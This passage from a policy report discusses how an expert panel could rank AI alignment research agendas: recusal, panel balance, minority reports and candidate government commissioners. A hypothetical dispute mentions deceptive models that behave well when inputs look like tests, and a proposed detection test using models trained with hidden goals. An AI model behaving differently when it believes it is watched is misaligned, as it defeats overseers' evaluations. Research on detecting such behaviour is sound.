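A recused member keeps their seat but leaves for any item in which they have an interest. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting how expert groups reach agreement, lists this as one way to handle conflicts that affect only some votes. *Deep caries management*, a European dental guideline, also excludes conflicted members when calculating the percentage of the panel that agrees.

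*Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society* bars members from voting if they wrote a paper that served as evidence for the guideline or if they have ties to a relevant company. A similar rule for alignment research would stop founders from scoring their own agendas. But the Japanese rule relies on members to declare their own conflicts, which makes it easy to evade.

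Recusal suits the FDA because a meeting usually concerns one product or a narrow topic. Across the 17 opioid meetings, the agency issued 496 invitations to members and recorded only 15 recusals. Recusal is harder to apply to a ranking because the agendas compete, so a member can help one agenda by giving the others low scores.

In the invented example, suppose the five developer employees may not score A but may still score B. A's mean score from the other ten members is now 3. If the five each give B their usual 3, B wins with a mean of 3.33. If they each give B a 1 instead, its mean falls to 2.67 and A wins, even though none of the five scored A.

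In a single ranking, every agenda competes with every other, so a rule that stops members from scoring their own agenda's competitors would cover all the other agendas. The panel could instead count only the differences between the scores each member gives. Giving every rival an equally low score would then have no effect, although a member could still mark down the closest rival and be generous to weaker ones. Medians would also help, since the five could not lower B's median below 3.5 in this example.

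Recusal probably leaves developer staff with too little to do. If an employer has an interest in 25 of 40 agendas, its employee can score only the other 15, which are likely to be the ones they know least about. Recusal is more useful for academics who have founded one agenda or whose university has one package under review. They should leave the room as well as give up their vote, because colleagues may hesitate to criticise an agenda in front of its founder.

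### Setting rival interests against each other

A commissioner could also accept that everyone has an interest and try to balance those interests on the panel. The panel might include employees of several developers, researchers who depend on grants and people from groups that campaign for tighter regulation.

The 2014 study of FDA votes seems to support this idea. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds of voting for the sponsor compared with members without ties, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these members each had ties to several companies, so the result provides little evidence about a panel on which each member works for just one.

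The findings of Lurie and colleagues are less encouraging. People with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, when they should have been tougher on it if rival interests cancelled out. The researchers suggest that any tie to industry may go with a favourable attitude to industry in general. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might similarly disagree about whose method is best but agree that outside tests should not delay a release.

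Opposing interests also have to be equally strong. Suppose people who would benefit from B replace five of the ten unconflicted members in the example and score A at 3 and B at 5. B then wins 3.83 to 3.67. If they give B a 4 instead, A wins 3.67 to 3.5. The result depends on how much each side exaggerates, and only five people on the panel have nothing to gain.

A company can also weaken this arrangement by funding the other side. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. These committees include patient and consumer representatives to bring in a public perspective. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that received money from a drug company, and at about 11% the money came from the sponsor of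 the drug under review. The study didn't test whether these ties affected any votes. In alignment research, a nonprofit might look like a counterweight to developers while relying on one of them for grants or computing power.

### The best combination for alignment research

The safest design is probably to give votes only to people without developer ties, hear developer staff as witnesses, and recuse members from decisions on agendas in which they have a stake. Publishing dissents would provide a further check if developers still managed to influence the panel.

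The arithmetic and the structure of a ranking support this combination more than the medical studies do, since the studies leave the size of the bias uncertain. If later evidence showed that panels without developer staff made much worse choices, giving those staff a minority of voting seats could be worth the risk. A commissioner could look for such evidence by comparing the witnesses' published scores with the results of funded projects two years later. If the witnesses predicted success much better than the panel did, even for agendas their employers had no interest in, the next edition could give them more influence.

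An exception may be necessary when only developers have the relevant knowledge. The commissioner could then give one of their employees a seat on a topic panel but no vote on the overall ranking.

### Schools of thought, career stages and countries

A panel without conflicts of interest can still be one-sided. All 15 members might be senior interpretability researchers from two American universities, with no shares in any company. The National Academies therefore assess balance separately from financial conflicts. They consider members' expertise and perspectives, as well as characteristics such as age, employment sector and location.

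Differences in outlook can affect recommendations even when no company is involved. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite a study of 12 guidelines in which those with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77), though the difference could be due to chance. Alignment researchers who have spent their careers on one method might likewise favor that method.

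Including people who disagree makes more sense than excluding people with strong views. For example, the panel could include both people who expect AI systems to deceive their developers deliberately and people who worry more about ordinary errors. The 2017 Canadian opioid guideline was meant to have a voting panel without financial or intellectual conflicts, according to *Views Towards a Novel Conflict of Interest Management Approach* (Honein-Abouhaidar, El Rayes and colleagues, 2020). That would be very hard in alignment research, where most people with enough expertise have already argued for some approach.

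Junior researchers often run the experiments that senior ones supervise, so they may know better which methods are difficult in practice. But they depend on senior colleagues for jobs and references, so a single doctoral student on a panel of professors is unlikely to contradict them. The panel should therefore include several junior members and collect anonymous scores before discussion begins.

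An exercise can have contributors from many countries but be controlled by people from only a few. The 2026 Singapore document had contributors from 13 countries, but its steering committee came from institutions in only four (Canada, China, Singapore and the United States). An alignment panel should therefore check the geographic balance of its voting members and writers as well as that of its full list of participants.

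A panel of 15 can't include every combination of school of thought, career stage and region, because even three schools, two stages and four regions make 24 combinations. Minimum numbers for each category are easier to meet because one person can count towards several. For example, the commissioner could require at least three members from each main school of thought, at least four who finished their training within the last ten years, and no more than half from any one country. It should set these numbers before it looks at candidates, and it should not waive the conflict-of-interest rules to fill a category.

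## Minority reports and recorded dissent

A panel chosen to include several schools of thought will probably not agree on one ranking, and funders need to know where the members differ. The 2026 Singapore document gave no such detail. An alignment panel could record disagreement in four ways, which vary in how much readers learn from them and how much they burden dissenting members.

### Four ways to record disagreement

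A minority report is a signed statement, published with the majority's conclusions, by panel members who reject part of them. A panel can instead record dissent in a footnote naming the dissenting member, a vote count, or a chart of anonymous scores.

| Form | What readers learn | What it costs the dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Signed minority report | Who disagrees, why, and what they would fund instead | Days of writing, and a public break with colleagues and perhaps a funder |
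| Attributed footnote | Who rejects a particular point, with a brief reason | An hour of writing, but the same loss of anonymity |
| Vote count | How many disagree | Little, unless colleagues guess who they are |
| Anonymous score distribution | How many disagree, and how strongly | Almost nothing |

The panel should publish vote counts and score distributions for every agenda, since doing so takes little effort. If a report states only that "the panel recommends" something, readers cannot tell whether the vote was 14 to 1 or 8 to 7. Averages can hide a split too. The mean and median are both 3 if all 15 members give an agenda 3 out of 5, but also if seven members give it 1, seven give it 5 and one gives it 3.

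The panel should list the scores for each agenda in a separate random order. Otherwise, readers could follow one member's scores across 40 agendas and work out who that member is.

However, scores don't show why members disagreed, and if the scores are anonymous, readers can't check whether the seven 5s came from people with something to gain. Readers can learn that only if members sign their names. A junior member who is looking for a job may decide not to, so signatures will tend to understate disagreement, and publishing the scores as well would show by how much.

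### Two dissents at the National Academies

Howard Schachman and Keith Yamamoto refused to support their panel's conclusions in *Responsible Science*, a 1992 report on research misconduct. The National Academy of Sciences' *Minority Statement* (1992) gives their reasons in about 300 words.

They thought the report's tone was unfair to scientists and institutions. In their view, it did not convey how much science depends on intellectual freedom and trust, and lacked conviction about the consequences when institutions act badly or fail to act.

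Schachman and Yamamoto also thought that the panel had failed to define misconduct clearly and that its category of "other misconduct" blurred the line between misconduct and questionable practices. They wanted government oversight, due process and strong sanctions for misconduct, but considered government intervention inappropriate for problems such as sloppiness or poor authorship practices.

Last, they objected that the panel had put too little stress on how institutions should respond to allegations. They wanted a regular, prompt and fair procedure, and they criticised a government alert system for listing people who were still under investigation. They also wanted the report to cover conflicts of interest, which they considered potentially more serious than the report's examples of fabrication and plagiarism.

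The statement is clear about what the two men rejected but offers no replacement text, so a reader who agrees with them still has no definition of misconduct to use. It also comes after the bibliography, where someone who reads only the recommendations could miss it. An alignment panel should ask dissenters for their own ranking and mention the dissent in its summary.

Disagreement had larger consequences for the National Research Council's *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), better known as BEIR III. The US Environmental Protection Agency had requested the study in 1976. The Academies released a version in May 1979 but stopped distributing it when they learned that many committee members thought the section on cancer and other effects on people exposed to radiation didn't reflect the full range of their opinions. Seven members redrafted that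 section, and the final report came out in July 1980.

The committee had enough data on high doses but little on low ones, so its members argued about how to extrapolate. In a linear model, the extra risk is proportional to the dose. In a pure quadratic model, it is proportional to the square of the dose, so it falls much faster as the dose gets smaller. A linear-quadratic model adds the two terms.

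Suppose all three models predict 1,000 extra cancers in a population that receives a high dose. At a tenth of that dose, the linear model predicts 100 and the quadratic model 10. A linear-quadratic model whose two parts contribute equally at the high dose predicts 55. People who accept the same high-dose data can therefore differ tenfold in how many extra cancers they expect at a low dose.

Many members preferred the linear-quadratic model, but Edward Radford, the committee's chair, supported the linear model, and Harald Rossi supported the quadratic model. Both wrote dissents, so the chair did not endorse his own committee's report.

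The final version included estimates from all three models. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to the EPA that it could use the linear estimates if society wanted to be cautious, or the linear-quadratic ones if society wanted the scientists' best judgement. The dispute therefore changed how the agency could use the report, but the two signed dissents were only part of the reason, because the wider group's objections had already forced the Academies to restate the section.

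A delay as long as the 14 months between the two versions would be too long for an alignment panel. If the panel's advice had a half-life of one year, it would lose 55% of its value in that time. Asking for dissents before publication would cause much less delay than discovering them afterwards.

The preface to BEIR III also explains that the Academies at the time printed each dissent without reviewing or editing it and took no responsibility for its content. The National Academies' current statement of their review principles doesn't mention dissent. It treats every report as a product of the institution and requires drafts to stay confidential even after publication. A dissenter under those rules probably could not quote an earlier draft to show what the majority had removed.

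### How international AI panels handle disagreement

The procedures for the International AI Safety Report gave dissenters less space. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedures for the first report. The chair and secretariat would seek consensus among the government-nominated experts. If the experts could not agree, the chair would decide. Nominees who still disagreed with the near-final text could ask for a footnote or a note in an appendix.

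The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) has a page of differing views with two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the tone was too negative and could make policymakers feel the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education, information and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

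None of the other 31 nominees recorded an objection, but the report's conclusion states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Seoighe may also have been speaking for others. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he described his role as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts.

For the 2026 edition, the nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Bengio and colleagues state that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, and their table of contents lists no section for differing views. A general disclaimer protects people who disagree, but readers can't tell from it which claims those people reject.

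The UN's scientific panel on AI uses a similar disclaimer, although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. In the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's 40 members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that the agreement was not unanimous. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues object that this obscures disagreements readers should see. They want the panel to publish how it treats minority positions and how much agreement counts as consensus.

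Both requests are reasonable, and an earlier proposal partly met them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested including notes of dissenting opinions and having an advisory council approve the final report, by a two-thirds majority if the council could not reach consensus.

### Whether dissent improves decisions

Consensus reports can omit information that readers need. *Minority Reports* (Dang, 2023) gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fourth assessment. Its scientists could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea levels, so they left the contribution out, and their projection was well below later observations. An alignment panel could make a similar mistake by leaving an agenda out of its budgets because members couldn't agree on how likely it was to succeed.

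Laboratory experiments suggest that disagreement can also improve the decision. In a 2006 experiment led by Stefan Schulz-Hardt, 135 groups of three chose between four job candidates. Each person had only part of the information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever succeeded. Groups that began divided did better, even when no member initially favoured the best candidate, and they did best when one member favoured that candidate from the start.

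Assigning a devil's advocate to argue against a group's choice seems to work less well than including someone who really disagrees. In 2002, Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups had a member who really preferred another option, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. A commissioner should therefore appoint people who actually disagree, as the balance rules for seats would require, rather than rely on a devil's advocate.

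These experiments apply only loosely to an alignment panel. The hiring task had a right answer that the researchers knew, and three strangers can share all their relevant information in an hour. The experiments also tested disagreement during a discussion, not the effect of publishing a dissent afterwards.

A published dissent can still affect the discussion if the majority knows about it beforehand. Dang quotes US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found that nothing did more than an impressive dissent to make the writer of a majority opinion refine and clarify it. This is one judge's experience, but it is a good reason to collect dissents while the majority can still change its text.

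### A filing rule for the exercise

The commissioner could put the following rule in the statement of task. The numbers are suggestions for a 15-member panel.

1. Any two members who may vote on an item can file a minority report about it. Each member may sign only one report per edition. A member who objects alone can add a signed footnote of up to 150 words.
2. The signers see the same scores, cost estimates and evidence as the majority's writers. They also get ten days of staff time and one costing of their own budget by the outside estimator.
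3. A minority report has at most 1,500 words and one table, which shows the signers' own tiers and how they would spend the smallest of the panel's worked budgets.
4. The signers announce their intention within a week of seeing the near-final ranking. They submit the text two weeks later, before external review begins.
5. The majority may reply in up to 750 words. The signers may correct factual errors in the reply and can withdraw their report at any time before publication.
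6. Both sides describe an observation that would change their minds and when they expect it, or state that they disagree about values.

Requiring two signatures filters out purely personal objections without silencing a small minority. Suppose each of the 15 members has a 5% chance of rejecting the ranking for a reason no one else shares. A one-signature rule would then produce a minority report in about 54% of editions. At least two members would object in 17% of editions, and they would also have to agree on a text. Requiring three signatures would lower the figure to 4%, but it would have excluded Schachman and Yamamoto.

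Equal access matters most when evidence is confidential. If only two or three members have seen a developer's unpublished results, those who sign a dissent could be arguing against evidence they haven't seen. One of the signers should be able to inspect it on the same terms, if that person has no conflict of interest.

If the panel's advice loses half its value each year, the three weeks for filing would reduce that value by about 4%. The panel could avoid most of this loss by checking facts and references during those weeks.

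Unlike the National Academies' 1980 practice, the rule sends dissents to the external reviewers. Exempting dissents from review protects signers from hostile editing but also lets them publish false claims. Reviewers could check whether the evidence in a dissent is sound, as the Academies' reviewers do for reports, without having to agree with its conclusions. The signers should decide what to change, but if they refuse to correct a factual error, the reviewers could add a short note below the text. If review leads the majority to change its ranking, the signers should get another week to revise the affected passages.

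Schachman and Yamamoto would have had trouble with the last clause, since no experiment could show whether a report has the right tone. Alignment panels will also have disputes that no experiment can settle, such as how much weight to give very unlikely but irreversible harms. When a dispute is labelled as one about values, the commissioner knows that it has to decide for itself, much as Handler told the EPA.

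### A split over interpretability

A hypothetical 15-member panel illustrates the rule. Two members have founded research agendas in the disputed areas and recuse themselves. Of the remaining 13, eight rank interpretability first and five rank monitoring first.

The majority argues that a deceptive model can behave well whenever its inputs look like a test, so researchers need to examine its internal workings. The minority doubts that interpretability tools will be reliable soon enough and would rather study how models behave.

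Staff first check whether a conditional ranking would resolve the disagreement. Two of the five dissenters put monitoring first only because they expect short timelines, and they accept the panel's ranking once it gives separate orders for short and long timelines. Of the three who still disagree, two file a minority report. The third is applying for a job with an interpretability group and doesn't want to sign it.

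A three-signature rule would have blocked the two dissenters, although five of the 13 voters originally shared their preference. The published scores still show that more than two people disagreed.

The two sides then compare how they would spend $10 million.

| Agenda | Majority | Minority | Amount in both budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Monitoring | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million |
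| All other agendas | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |

They agree on $8 million of the $10 million, assuming they divide the last row the same way. The ranking alone would have made the dispute look much larger, because they disagree about first place.

Next, both sides have to say what would change their minds. They agree on a test in which an independent group trains 20 models with hidden goals and mixes them with 20 ordinary ones. Two teams get the same budget and eight weeks to find the models with hidden goals. The interpretability team can examine the models' internal workings, while the other team can only observe behaviour. If the interpretability team finds at least five more of these models than the other team, with no more false alarms, the minority will accept the majority's order. If it leads by one or less, the majority will put monitoring first. A lead of two to four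 leaves the question open.

External reviewers would probably object that 20 hidden goals are too few. Even if the teams are equally good, each with an independent 50% chance of finding each goal, the interpretability team will lead by five or more about 8% of the time. With 80 hidden goals and a required lead of 20, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The larger test would cost more, but it could settle how to spend $2 million in each round of grants.

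Winning the test would not prove that interpretability works on future models, since goals that researchers plant may be easier to find than goals that arise in training. The minority could fairly insist that the agreement state this limit. The next panel would still have a result to discuss alongside the same two opinions.

### Excuses, capture and lost consensus

A minority report could give a funder that dislikes the ranking an excuse to ignore it. Dang cites research in which even modest scientific dissent weakened public support for environmental policy. A foundation's board might react the same way to a headline about a split panel, although funders have more time than the public to read the reasons for the dissent.

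The commissioner can reduce this risk by promising in advance to fund whatever appears in both budgets. In the invented case, it could then not use the dissent as an excuse to withhold the $8 million. The promise doesn't protect the other $2 million, and a funder determined to ignore advice will still find a reason to do so.

Dissent left out of a report can still become public. In 2014, five members of a US panel on high blood pressure published their objection to one of its treatment targets in a separate journal article. Readers of the panel's guideline could easily have missed the article, which appeared without a reply from the panel.

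Manufactured dissent is a more serious problem. Companies have long promoted doubt about research on the hazards of products such as tobacco. Dang considers capture by special interests perhaps the most pressing objection to minority reports. Under a two-signature rule, a developer would need to win over only two of 15 members.

Dang's main remedy is to require signatures, so that readers know who is behind a dissent. An alignment panel should also print each member's declared interests next to their name, for both the signers and the majority. The voting rules also help, because they would prevent a developer's employee from signing. These measures would not reveal a member who hopes to work for a developer later. Dang concedes that minority reports may not suit a community that special interests have already captured, and this is a real concern for alignment because researchers depend on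 developers for jobs and models. But a captured majority would do more damage than a captured minority, and if the majority were captured, an honest minority would need a way to object.

The available counts don't support the concern that allowing dissent makes members less willing to compromise. The US National Institutes of Health allowed minority reports in a programme that produced more than 160 consensus reports between 1977 and 2013, and its panels used the option three times. In the Many Smiles Collaboration, 21 laboratories with conflicting views tested whether facial expressions affect emotions. They agreed beforehand that dissenters could publish their own statements, but nobody needed to, because the main paper covered the disagreements well enough. The organisers reported that this agreement made people more confident about taking part.

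A low number of dissents is only moderately reassuring, because it could also mean that members felt pressure to agree. The US Supreme Court illustrates the opposite risk, that dissent becomes routine. Its decisions were usually unanimous until the 1940s, and most are now divided.

If each member may sign only one minority report, 15 members can produce at most seven reports with two signatures each. The right to withdraw a dissent gives both sides a reason to keep talking. For example, two signers might accept a footnote instead of a minority report if the majority agrees to move $1 million to monitoring. The secretariat should record how many members announce a dissent, how many later withdraw it, and what changes persuaded them. After two editions, the commissioner would have some evidence of whether the rule encourages or discourages compromise.

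## Governments as commissioners

A ranking of research priorities has little effect if the organization that commissioned it has no grants to redirect. Government agencies, usually NASA, have commissioned most decadal surveys so far. Alignment research has no agency like NASA, so it is less obvious who should commission the exercise.

### Four tests

A credible commissioner would pass four tests:

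1. It controls enough money to act on the ranking.
2. It can bind itself to respond.
3. It doesn't gain from a particular ranking.
4. Researchers will give it their time.

The first test has direct support. The National Academies write in their current principles that their work "should have a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on our advice". Under this wording, one body could pay for a study and another could act on it. The other three tests are inferences from how surveys work.

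The grant budget a commissioner needs depends on what the exercise costs. Suppose an edition costs $2 million. A commissioner with $35 million to give out would spend about 6% of it on advice, so the remaining grants would have to achieve about 6% more per dollar to break even. A commissioner with $10 million would spend 20%, and its grants would have to achieve 25% more per dollar, so a small fund shouldn't commission the exercise alone.

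A commissioner could commit to responding to the recommendations without committing to follow them. For example, it could promise that by a fixed date it will publish a reply listing what it will fund, what it won't, and why.

### Would the National Academies take the job?

A US agency would probably turn first to the National Academies, which refuse work that has an insufficient evidence base or appears to have a foregone conclusion. They also avoid sponsors that people may see as advocates and projects that would require value judgements.

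Thin evidence is often the reason to fund research, and a survey can recommend what to study without endorsing an answer. A survey of alignment research could therefore still be useful even though forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades and the systems that worry people most don't exist yet. The Academies have already published a research agenda for machine learning in safety-critical settings. They would probably refuse to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, but comparing 40 agendas, with costs and stated uncertainties, is much closer to their usual work.

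The Academies' rule on value judgements is probably meant for studies whose main question is moral or political. Read literally, it would also bar their own space surveys, since nobody can prove that studying habitable planets matters more than studying black holes. The commissioner can still help by settling the most contentious values itself. It could specify the scale of harm in the statement of task and decide for itself how much weight to give unlikely catastrophes. It should also let the panel conclude that a research agenda needs no more public money, because otherwise the study would look like advocacy for a bigger budget.

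So neither rule seems to bar an alignment study, although the wording of the request could. A third rule, which affects the schedule, is that the Academies don't revise published reports except to make minor factual corrections soon after release. They may examine a topic again, but a light update that moves agendas between tiers would have to be a new report with its own review.

### What US law requires of NASA

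Section 20305 of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* requires NASA's administrator to make agreements with the National Academies "on a periodic basis" for surveys of Earth science, space science and aeronautics. Each survey recommends priorities for the next decade. The agreements must include independent estimates of missions' life-cycle costs and technical readiness "whenever possible". NASA must also ask each survey committee to name conditions or events that would justify reopening its priorities, such as significant cost growth or a scientific advance.

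The section's flexible wording would suit alignment research. It sets no fixed interval between surveys, so a similar law could allow an edition every two years. The phrase "whenever possible" would let estimators skip a theoretical agenda that has nothing to price yet.

The U.S. Code's *Decadal results* section requires NASA only to take current surveys into account in the budget request, so NASA could comply by considering a recommendation and rejecting it. Section 30503 sets a stricter reporting duty. It requires NASA to report to two congressional committees by 1 March each year on the results of outside reviews of its science divisions and on what it did in response.

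Congress went further in 2011, when it passed a spending law stating that NASA "shall implement" the latest planetary survey and follow its decision rules (reproduced in a note to the U.S. Code's *National Academies decadal surveys*). The survey's flagship mission could still go ahead only if NASA could scale it down and fit its cost within the money Congress provided. Agencies usually follow survey priorities strictly, "budgets permitting", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *National Academies*.

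An alignment commissioner could copy the reporting duty without a law by promising to publish its reply to the ranking within 90 days and, a year later, a list of what it has funded. A law would make that promise harder for the next minister or agency head to drop.

### Which governments pay for outside work

Many governments now have institutes that test AI models, but few of these institutes pay outside researchers. Most of the table comes from the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), which maps public and philanthropic funding. The report focuses on cyber risks, so it may miss some alignment grants.

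| Government | Main evaluation body | Money for outside research |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | More than £27 million for alignment, including partners' money |
| Canada | National AI safety institute | Part of a C$27 million safety programme; separate joint projects worth several million dollars each |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None from the centre; universities apply mainly to the National Science Foundation (NSF) |
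| European Union | European Commission, which plans a new evaluation capacity | Research programmes with some AI security topics; no separate alignment budget identified |
| France | INESIA | Not specified |
| Germany | AI security institute, approved in June 2026 | None so far from the institute |
| Japan | AI safety institute | None from the institute |

The German and Japanese institutes could give a panel evidence about models, but neither has grants it could redirect in response to a ranking. Singapore isn't in the table because it is unclear how much it spends on outside alignment research.

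### The United Kingdom's Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund began with more than £15 million and reached £27 million by February 2026. Its public backers include Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Companies and philanthropies also contribute, including OpenAI, which provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

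The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment. Sixty projects won grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of about £450,000.

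This process selected projects without ranking the agendas behind them, and the institute's list of research areas isn't a ranking either. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers some fields in much more detail than others, mainly because the institute's staff or collaborators had already worked on them. The institute warns readers not to take the extra detail as a sign of importance. The original list had many questions about debate and related methods, and the institute deliberately favoured areas it thought other safety researchers underrated. A panel could use the list to find candidates, but it shouldn't infer priorities from the length of each entry.

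The applications may be more useful. They show what hundreds of teams wanted to do, and the 101 full proposals include budgets that an estimator could compare with actual spending as the grants run. The institute would need the applicants' permission to share the applications.

The UK narrowly passes the first test, on money, because the first round was about the size of the $35 million fund in the example above. The AI Security Institute has also made other grants. According to its *Strengthening AI resilience*, it awarded 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect critical infrastructure and other systems in which organisations deploy AI.

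The second test is a bigger problem. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. If a panel had spent the spring ranking agendas for the second round, the fund would have been closed by the time it delivered its advice.

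The government did have money for the institute as a whole. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for it, to pay for testing, research and technical standards. The announcement doesn't mention outside alignment grants. If the institute reserved £20 million of this for a round of such grants that opened after the ranking came out, it would come much closer to passing the second test.

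It would also have to award grants faster. Applications for the first round opened on 30 July 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, and the institute announced the winners almost seven months later. If advice loses half its value each year, it would have lost about a third by then. The institute could copy the quicker process of its Challenge Fund, another scheme for outside researchers, which aims to decide within four weeks of receiving a full application.

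On the third test, the institute would have the same two weaknesses as a commissioner that it would have as an estimator: it does alignment research itself, and it relies on developers for early access to their models. The wider government also has ties to developers, since the October package includes up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. None of this shows that the government would distort a ranking, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said its contribution would not influence how the Alignment Project selects projects. But it would be safer for UKRI to commission the exercise, because it funds research across many fields, and for the institute to supply records and technical facts.

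The institute does best on the fourth test. Its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, both Turing Award winners. The 800 grant applications are weaker evidence than they seem that researchers would serve on a panel, because applying for a grant is not the same as giving 30 unpaid days. The board couldn't simply become the panel. One of its seven members works for Google DeepMind, and another, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

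### The United States

In the United States, the experts on frontier models and the money for outside research are in different agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has assessed dozens of frontier models, some of them in classified settings, but it doesn't fund outside research. The NSF pays for most of the open university work on AI and cybersecurity, and its budget is under pressure. According to the Paris Peace Forum, no single federal open call has directed as much money to AI safety as the largest philanthropic call.

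Political support in principle hasn't closed the funding gap. Transformer reported in July 2025 that the White House had called for similar funding a week before Britain launched the Alignment Project. A year later, the Paris Peace Forum described a national-security strategy of testing models and strengthening defences, but not funding outside research.

The NSF would be a better commissioner than the centre because it awards grants and has co-sponsored decadal surveys. It also has less at stake in the ranking because it doesn't sell AI models or test them for the government. The centre could check technical claims, but some of its evidence is classified, and a panel that relied on that evidence would have trouble explaining its ranking to outside researchers.

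Congress could give one of these bodies a duty like NASA's. In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill could include a short clause modelled on section 20305. The agency would also need a grant budget, since without one it would have to rely on other funders to act on the advice it commissioned. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

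The next Congress may be more receptive. Writing after the November 2026 elections, Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that concern about AI crosses party lines. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin therefore favors measures that both parties already support and bills that Congress has to pass anyway. Paying for a research survey is probably less divisive than regulating companies, so it is a reasonable candidate for either route.

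### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

Canada funds external AI safety research, partly through multi-year projects on robust, secure and safe AI supported jointly by its research council and its signals-intelligence agency. The work is unclassified and the researchers can publish it, which removes one objection to intelligence funding. The agency may still prefer security research to work on topics such as chatbot flattery. A $2 million exercise would also cost about a tenth of Canada's C$27 million safety programme. Canada is therefore better suited to sharing the cost, as it already does in the Alignment Project, than to paying for the exercise alone.

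The European Union has far larger research programmes, but it is unclear how much of their funding an alignment ranking could influence. The Commission's July 2026 plan for AI and cybersecurity promises research support through two of them, Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, including a first topic on making models robust to attack. The Paris Peace Forum found that it was not yet settled whether these measures would support independent research or mainly regulatory testing and practical deployment. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, so a ranking from a panel that starts now would be more useful for planning its successor.

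The Commission has its own stake in the priorities because it enforces the AI Act. Better tests of AI systems would make its job easier, while theoretical work on future systems might not help for years. It could pass the third test more easily if its research department commissioned the exercise and the officials who enforce the Act had no say in the statement of task. It has a head start on the fourth test because it has already recruited 60 experts for its scientific panel.

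Singapore's two meetings on safety research brought together people from American and Chinese companies, which would be hard to repeat if the American or Chinese government were the commissioner. No funder has committed to following the resulting document, though, so Singapore has shown that it can host such meetings but not yet that it can influence funding.

These governments might do better to commission the exercise jointly. UKRI and Canada's research council could pay for it and reserve grants for the research it prioritizes, and Singapore could host the meetings. None of them has proposed this arrangement, which is inferred from what each has done separately.

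### Political risk

A government that commissions a ranking can lose interest before receiving it. The clearest example in alignment research is Britain's cancelled summer round.

In 2025, the US Department of Energy disbanded six science advisory committees, including the High Energy Physics Advisory Panel, under which P5 had worked, and replaced them with one committee for its whole Office of Science. P5's ten-year plan was then less than two years old. In 2019, an executive order had told federal agencies to close at least a third of the advisory committees that no law required. The best argument for a mandate in law is that an agency can easily abolish a panel that exists only because the agency wants it.

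A commissioner's budget and statement of task are better guides to its support for alignment research than its name. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the Alignment Project opened five months later. The US institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year, and its remit did become narrower.

A remit can also shift while the budget grows. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the AI Security Institute's current work as testing new models and preparing for incidents involving AI agents. The Budget then provided £40 million for a separate unit to investigate and respond to such incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). These are sensible reactions to a year of serious incidents. But this urgent work competes for the same staff and ministerial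 attention as a three-year grant for theory, and no one is naturally placed to defend a research ranking in a crisis.

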